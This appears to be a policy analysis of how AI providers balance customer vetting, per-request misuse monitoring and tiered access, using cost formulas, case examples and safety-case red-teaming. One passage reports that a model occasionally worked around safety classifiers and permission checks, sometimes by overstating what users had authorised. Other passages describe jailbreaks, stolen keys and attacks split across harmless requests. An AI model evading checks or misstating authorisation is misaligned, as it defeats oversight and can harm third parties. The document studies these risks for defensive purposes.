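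| Borrowed login | One user active in two places, or using a model outside the assigned job | Hardware keys, seat limits, separate permission for each model |
| False claim of testing | Targets that the contract doesn't cover, or a pace no person could sustain | Continued monitoring against the declared job, periodic rechecks |
| Mass false accounts | Shared payment methods, matching timing and near-identical prompts across accounts | Identity checks, revocation of the whole network |
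| Product used as a relay | Unrelated projects and languages within one account | Separate approval for customer-facing work, retained logs |

ShinyHunters affiliates used one key for three weeks. Replacing keys every seven days, as Anthropic requires for Defense Access, could have limited them to one week, but it would have done little against the group that attacked thirty companies in four days. One hacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so a key that expires within an hour offers much better protection than one that lasts a week. Even an hourly key fails if the thief is still inside the customer's systems and can steal the next one. Anthropic describes malware that kept sending criminals new login sessions after victims had reset the old ones.

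Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that an identity check connects a real person to an account, while a hardware key protects that account at each later login. A stolen password alone is then not enough to log in. A hardware key doesn't protect an API key that a programmer has published by mistake, and it can't stop approved users from logging in and letting friends use the model.

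Seat limits reduce the number of people who could leak access. If each of 3,000 people has an independent 0.1% chance of leaking access in a given month, the chance of at least one leak that month is about 95%. For 75 people, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team tier, it is about 7%. Contractors have to count towards the limit too, or the provider will underestimate how many people could leak access.

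An honest customer's account can become dangerous even if the vetting was sound, so some monitoring has to continue after approval. Jackson and colleagues capped their model's reduction in screening for trusted travellers at 75%, because terrorists might trick or force an honest traveller into carrying a weapon. A traveller could also become a terrorist after gaining approval. They would therefore worry about anyone who held trusted status for six months or more without a new check, and suggest one or two extra checks a year, partly at random times.

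If the system has a record of the declared job, it can detect when a tester with a contract for one hospital starts scanning a bank. Each of the espionage group's tasks looked legitimate on its own, but a record of the account's activity over several weeks would have shown attacks on many unrelated organisations. Detecting mass false accounts requires comparing activity across customers. In an example from Anthropic, a harmless prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts.

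These comparisons depend on stored records, which some customers don't want the provider to keep. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic has introduced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. Automatic checks can still raise an alarm then, but investigators may find it harder to work out what an intruder did beforehand. Stored logs are also of little use if nobody looks at them. Anthropic learned about the contractors' misuse of its models from an outsider, although requests for a model outside their assigned work should have been easy to spot.

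Once the provider finds the abuse, it has to decide how much access to revoke. Banning a network's accounts one by one rarely works. At 100 bans a day, removing the proxy service's 20,000 accounts would take 200 days, even if the service opened no new ones. If someone steals a customer's key, the provider can cancel it immediately and leave the rest of the customer's access in place. Banning the whole account could leave an approved security team without its tools just as it discovers that an intruder has been in its systems.

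## Deciding what to approve in advance and what to check each time

Criminals can steal approved access and approved users can abuse it, so approval rarely removes the need for monitoring. But a monitor that keeps blocking an approved customer's work defeats the purpose of the approval. Designers have to decide how much to rely on approval and monitoring separately for each class of use, because a menu-based product and a security firm's account need very different treatment.

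### Five questions about a class of use

| Question | Rely more on approval when | Rely more on checking each request when |
|---|---|---|
| How open-ended is the input? | The provider can test every prompt | Users send free text, files or long agent tasks |
| How severe and how divisible is the harm? | The worst answer does little damage | One answer could do great damage, or many small answers add up to it |
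| Does legitimacy show in the text? | Honest and criminal users send the same requests | Harmful requests read differently from honest ones |
| How stable is the use? | The software, model and customers rarely change | New clients, tools or models arrive every few weeks |
| How much traffic shares one approval? | A few known people send many requests | There is too little traffic to repay the vetting, or so many users that somebody will leak access |

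The severity of the possible harm can outweigh the other considerations. If a single answer could seriously help someone make a weapon that kills thousands of people, the provider should require approval, keep monitoring afterwards, and consider not offering the capability at all. Tests before release may be enough if the worst answer would waste a few hours of a customer's time.

The number of answers an attacker needs affects what the monitor should read. If the attacker needs many, a weak monitor may be enough, as long as it keeps a history of the account. If the attacker needs only one, the monitor has to act before the user receives it.

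The amount of traffic matters because vetting has a fixed cost. Suppose a reviewer who costs $40 an hour spends three hours on an application, so vetting it costs $120. If the ordinary monitor wrongly refuses one in five of the applicant's requests, and each refusal costs the applicant $5, the vetting pays for itself after 120 requests. If the monitor wrongly refuses only one request in 10,000, it takes 240,000 requests.

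A provider needs both defences for some users. A penetration tester writes free-text requests, so a monitor has to check each one. But the text doesn't show whether the tester is legitimate, so the provider also has to establish that in advance.

### When monitoring approved traffic pays

Suppose a provider has approved a customer and wants to know whether to keep checking the customer's requests. Let p be the share of those requests that are misuse, d the monitor's detection rate, and H the harm from each harmful request that gets an answer. The monitor prevents an average of p × d × H of harm per request. It costs m to run, and it wrongly refuses a share f of requests at a cost of C each. Monitoring therefore pays when

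p × d × H > m + f × C

or, after rearranging, when

p > (m + f × C) / (d × H)

As an illustration, suppose each check costs $0.0001, one request in 10,000 meets a false refusal that costs $5, the monitor catches half of misuse, and each harmful request does $10,000 of damage. The right-hand side is then

($0.0001 + $0.0005) / $5,000 = 0.00000012

so monitoring pays if more than about one request in 8 million is misuse. None of these inputs is a measurement, and the table shows what happens when one of them changes.

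| Change to the example | Monitoring pays if misuse exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 8.3 million |
| The check is free | 1 in 10 million |
| False refusals rise to 5 in 10,000 | 1 in 1.9 million |
| Each false refusal costs $50 | 1 in 980,000 |
| The monitor catches only 10% of misuse | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Each harmful request does only $100 of damage | 1 in 83,000 |

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reported the rate of 5 in 10,000 for live traffic, so that figure is the more realistic of the two.

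A provider can't tell from a customer's good record that misuse is below such a low break-even point. If its monitor misses half of misuse, the provider would need about 50 million requests without a detection to be 95% confident that the true rate was under one in 8.3 million. A firm that sends 10,000 requests a day would take almost 14 years to send that many. The provider therefore needs another reason to exempt a customer from monitoring, such as that the customer's product can't produce a dangerous answer.

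### What cheap probes leave to argue about

Compute used to be a good reason to exempt approved customers from per-request checks. Anthropic says its newer classifiers add about 1% to compute, compared with 23.7% for the first version. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the company's most capable generally available model, Claude Fable 5.2, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A request with 2,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens costs 3.6 cents. If the classifiers add the same percentage to the price as to compute, the first version would add about 0.85 cents per request and the newer ones about 0.036 cents.

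With the other figures unchanged, monitoring with the older classifiers is worthwhile only if misuse exceeds one in about 550,000 requests. With the newer classifiers, the threshold is one in 5.8 million. Even if these cost nothing to run, it would fall only to one in 10 million, so further savings on compute would hardly affect the decision.

Specialist customers are a partial exception, because a cascade may send nearly all of a security firm's traffic to its expensive stage. If the newer system costs 1% when it escalates 5.5% of traffic, it would cost about 18%, or $0.0065 for the same request, when it escalates everything. That is still small compared with the cost of interrupting an expert.

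False refusals and privacy are the stronger reasons for an exemption. A provider can reduce false refusals by having the monitor alert a reviewer instead of blocking the request, but then a person reads the customer's work, which is worse for privacy. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that checking every query affects users' privacy much more directly than older rules about how developers train models.

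The formula can include privacy as another cost per request. If a firm would pay one cent a request to keep its clients' code out of the provider's records, the break-even point in the original example rises to one in 470,000. Most of the privacy loss comes from storing requests and letting people read them, since a probe can score text without storing it. Anthropic's planned system for monitoring data in the customer's own storage could therefore weaken the privacy argument too, though a firm that has promised its clients complete secrecy may still object to an automatic check.

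### Where the calculation fails

The formula is least useful for rare catastrophes. If one harmful request could do $10 billion of damage, monitoring in the example would be worth its cost if more than one request in 8.3 trillion were misuse. At that rate, a provider that handles a billion requests a day would see one misuse about every 23 years. Nobody can measure a rate that low, so the result depends on a guess.

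A more serious fault is that the formula compares monitoring only with no monitoring. Suppose one request in a trillion leads to a $10 billion disaster. At a billion requests a day, a disaster would happen about every 1,000 days. A monitor that catches half of them costs $600,000 a day and prevents an expected $5 million of damage a day, so it pays for itself. But a disaster would still happen about every five and a half years, which no provider should accept. For harms on this scale, the provider has to set a limit on the remaining risk and withhold the capability if it can't meet that limit.

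The misuse rate, p, also depends on whether the provider monitors the channel. An approved channel may have little misuse partly because criminals know that the provider monitors it. If the provider stops and criminals find out, p will rise. Similarly, a trusted-traveller scheme helps only while few attackers get into it.

Finally, the formula assigns harm to single requests. If an attack is spread over 50 harmless-looking requests, none of them does $10,000 of damage by itself. In that case, it is better to apply the formula to accounts. Then p is the share of accounts that pursue a harmful project, d is the chance of stopping such a project before it finishes, and the costs are totals over the life of an account.

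### A fixed-template product

The provider can approve the advice tool with three menus and 8,000 possible prompts in advance and leave out the classifier. The tool's input is closed, its use is stable, and a bad answer about passwords might do $10 of damage. With the other figures from the example, monitoring is worth its cost only if more than one answer in 8,300 is harmful. The cheapest set of tests, with 100 clean samples of each prompt, already puts an upper limit of about one in 270,000 on the average rate. The provider should still confirm that each request matches the approved template, which ordinary software can do exactly and at almost no cost, and should repeat the tests when the model changes.

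If a bad answer could do $10,000 of damage, monitoring becomes cheaper unless the tool is extremely popular. The tests would need about 25 million clean samples to bring the estimated average damage below the break-even point, which would cost $250,000 at one cent each. The same money would pay for monitoring 417 million requests, including the cost of false refusals. Unlike testing for average damage, monitoring also protects against an attacker who finds the one bad prompt and sends it repeatedly.

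### A penetration-testing firm

For a testing firm, the answers are nearly the opposite. Its staff write free text and upload code, and their requests look the same as a criminal's. A single exploit can do serious damage, each new client changes the work, and up to 75 people may share the approval. It would be unwise to rely on the model to judge the firm's claims, since Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5.

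So the firm needs approval before it can do its main work, and Anthropic requires a second approval before the firm can serve clients. Anthropic also advises customers to keep each tier in its own workspace or role.

The provider should then change what the monitor does when it finds something suspicious. If the ordinary monitor would wrongly refuse 5% of the firm's requests, at $5 per refusal, these errors would cost an average of 25 cents per request. Blocking would then be worthwhile only if more than about one request in 20,000 was misuse. Alternatively, the monitor could compare requests with the declared job and send one in 1,000 to a reviewer for a five-minute check costing $3.33. This might prevent only a fifth of the harm, because the user would already have the first answers. But it would still be worthwhile if more than about one request in 200,000 was misuse, even including the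 higher cost of the cascade. A firm that sends 10,000 requests a day would generate ten reviews a day.

Honest testers need some monitoring too, because an AI agent can exceed its instructions. In internal use at Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Such cases were very rare, but if a tester's agent attacks the wrong company, the tester has a serious problem even if nobody intended the attack.

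### An anonymous chat user

A provider can't approve an anonymous user's requests in advance, because the user can type anything and change subject at any time. If one request in 10,000 from such users is harmful, the misuse rate is more than 800 times the break-even rate in the original example. The provider should check every request and set a stricter threshold than it would for identified users, because a banned anonymous user can return with a new email address and continue an attack.

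The provider can avoid asking everyone for identification by sending requests in restricted fields to a weaker model and asking for evidence only from people who want the stronger one. Professionals then have a reason to apply for the stronger model, and a curious student who doesn't apply still gets an answer, though a somewhat worse one.

### Access controls, universal monitoring and capability tiers

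Wybitul argues for access controls as the main answer to dual use. A first version would have only two categories. General programming and everyday questions would need no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and cybersecurity beyond basic textbook material would require the user to belong to a recognised institution. An outside company would check the user's work email and ask an authorised representative of the institution to confirm it.

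The system would refuse unverified users who clearly request restricted material and show them which credential they need. In borderline cases, it would answer but keep fuller records for later review. It would answer verified users without interruption and log their use. It would refuse clearly harmful requests from anyone.

This proposal makes the classifier's task easier, because the text of a question usually shows whether it concerns advanced virology but often doesn't show whether the person asking means harm. The approach can also stop an unverified attacker who splits a harmful task into innocent questions, if those questions fall inside the restricted category. But a category broad enough to include them will also block many students and hobbyists. Wybitul accepts that access controls bring friction, unequal access and a loss of privacy.

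The plan still needs classifiers, and Wybitul suggests building them into the model. A small module would learn the restricted subject, and the model would learn to open a "gate" to it whenever a request required that knowledge. Opening the gate would trigger the credential check. Attackers could then no longer exploit a separate monitor that is less capable than the model it guards. Researchers have since tested removable modules in fairly small models, but they chose which modules to switch on themselves, so the gates remain unproven.

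Monitoring everyone is the main alternative, although few developers argue for monitoring alone. Anthropic came close to this position in June 2026, when it required 30-day storage of all traffic on its most capable class of models, including traffic from approved partners. Anthropic said it needed the data to find new jailbreaks, detect attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false alarms. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee read it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

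The low break-even rates above and the history of stolen keys, which approval can't detect, support this view. Universal monitoring also treats a freelancer the same as a large firm. But it can't tell harmful requests from legitimate ones when they look identical, and its effectiveness depends on the attacker's skill. Ansari rated 20 ways of governing AI models in use and found that 15 already had working commercial components, but they are ready only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low to medium capability. Ansari also notes that identity checks, which make bans effective, are harder to apply to huge numbers of automated requests than to a few large customers renting computers to train models.

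In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) instead propose setting access by what the whole system can do. The lowest tier, for learning, has deliberately limited models that anyone may use anonymously. The middle tier, for research and development, requires more identification as the models become more capable. The top tier has models at or near the frontier. Only vetted organisations could use them, and they would be subject to full record-keeping and could lose access. Independent public bodies would assign the tiers so that developers don't judge their own products.

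Each system gets a score from 1 to 3 for capability (C), autonomy (A), the consequences of failure in its field (D), and its declared use and safety record (S). Its tier is the highest of the four:

T = max(C, A, D, S)

An agent that scores 2, 3, 1 and 1 therefore belongs in the top tier. Calling a powerful model a teaching aid doesn't lower its tier.

This is a cautious rule for rare catastrophes, because it doesn't depend on a classifier catching the one dangerous request. It is also blunt. Applied literally, it would put Fable 5.2 in the top tier however good its safeguards were, and ordinary subscribers would lose access to it even for tasks such as editing spreadsheets. Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate powerful AI in fewer hands and that it relies on evaluation methods that are still new.

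The three positions differ mainly in which mistakes they treat as tolerable. For ordinary uses, the figures support cheap monitoring of all users. Access controls add the most when the text of a request can't show who is making it. Limits on the whole system are easiest to justify when missing even one harmful request would be intolerable.

### One model under two sets of rules

Anthropic's current arrangement combines parts of all three. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that anyone can use the model as Fable, which has strong safeguards, and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use it as Mythos. The classifiers thus sort requests by subject, and approved organisations get broader access.

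The safeguards seem to reduce performance only slightly on work outside the restricted subjects. On a test of long scientific tasks for AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Approval matters much more for security work. Mythos 5.2 scored 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws, while many such requests to Fable would go to a weaker model.

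Claude Security, a code scanner, is a middle option for customers who need Mythos 5's results but not unrestricted use of the model. Anthropic added Mythos 5 to the scanner in August 2026 and said that partners' defensive tools would get it later.

The split is a sensible compromise for most uses, because an accountant doesn't have to prove anything and a penetration tester can apply for access. But a universal jailbreak of Fable would give an anonymous attacker roughly the access that Anthropic gives security firms only after vetting them.

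### Testing the whole arrangement

A provider can test this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk stays below a stated limit. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) work through one for a hypothetical AI assistant in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. They consider people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who would need at least two weeks to attempt something very harmful.

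Experts first write a set of requests that an attacker would need to make. Red-teamers then try to get the model to answer them despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many of the requests each red-teamer has got answered after each hour of effort. These records are more informative than a detection rate because they show how much the safeguards slow an attacker down.

Clymer and colleagues test account bans separately, since red-teamers who keep losing their accounts would spend little time looking for jailbreaks. In the main test, the system notifies them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. Another team sets the size of that penalty by measuring how long it takes to get round the identity checks and open a new account. Experts estimate the effect of illegal methods that this team can't use, such as buying a stolen identity.

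The developer next turns this delay into an estimate of harm. The expected damage in a year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts, D is the damage from a success, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. Safeguards leave the attacker's requests unchanged but delay them:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

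Here r is the number of requests, Q is the number the attacker would make per day without safeguards, and E(r) is the extra time the attacker needs to evade the safeguards for all r requests.

For example, suppose a novice attacker needs 300 answers, asks ten questions a day, and has a 10% chance of success after getting them all. Without safeguards, this takes 30 days. If finding jailbreaks and replacing accounts adds 90 days, it takes 120. Suppose also that 40% of novices would keep going for 30 days but only 5% for 120. With ten attempts a year, the safeguards reduce the expected number of successes from 0.4 to 0.05 a year. If novices without AI would succeed 0.02 times a year, the assistant with safeguards adds 0.03 successes a year. The developer then compares the expected damage from these added successes with its limit.

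A provider with approved channels should also test the other ways an attacker could get access. One team could apply for approval as a fake but realistic security firm. Another could start with a working key from an approved account and see how many harmful answers it gets before anyone notices. If the fake application takes 25 days and the looser monitor adds only five days, the attacker finishes in 60 days instead of 120. The safety case then has to use the 60-day figure, because an attacker will choose the easiest route.

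The provider should also test honest use, which the example safety case doesn't cover. It could ask approved penetration testers and biologists to do a normal week's work, and count how often the system interrupts them. Otherwise a system could pass by refusing almost everything.

Testing has to continue after release, because many more people will be looking for jailbreaks. In the example, the developer keeps paying red-teamers, searches the internet for new methods, and promises to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month if the risk is about to pass the limit. Clymer and colleagues simulated a sudden universal jailbreak and found that risk took three months to reach the limit, so a one-month response was fast enough. Both periods depend on the numbers they chose, and they call the whole model a toy with highly uncertain inputs.

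They also say that this kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests can do great harm. An attacker who needs one afternoon with a jailbroken model will finish long before a monthly deadline. For such uses, the provider has to keep the capability out of the public model or show that its safeguards will hold even if there is no time to repair them.

### What should move the line

A provider should decide in advance which findings would make it tighten or loosen its rules, because it will be under pressure once the findings arrive. Anthropic was under such pressure when it added a classifier to Fable 5 after the US export controls. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) describes the change. Anthropic might have weighed the extra false refusals more calmly if it had written a rule beforehand.

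Some findings should lead the provider to tighten its rules immediately. If a red team gets into an approved channel much faster than before, the safety case overestimates how long attackers would be delayed. If someone misuses an account that the provider had exempted from monitoring, the provider should restore the monitor at once. One case is weak evidence of the true rate of misuse, but a monitor that uses few resources is worth restoring before better statistics are available.

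Providers can loosen the rules when a better classifier makes fewer mistakes or when publicly available models already give the same help. An approved customer's clean record can justify fewer human reviews, but not an end to automatic checks.

Providers should review every earlier decision when they introduce a new model, even for customers whose work hasn't changed, because an exemption that was reasonable for the old model may be far too generous for the new one. Suppose the new model raises the harm from a misused request from $10,000 to $1 million. In the original example, monitoring would then be worth its cost if more than one request in about 830 million were misused, instead of one in 8.3 million.
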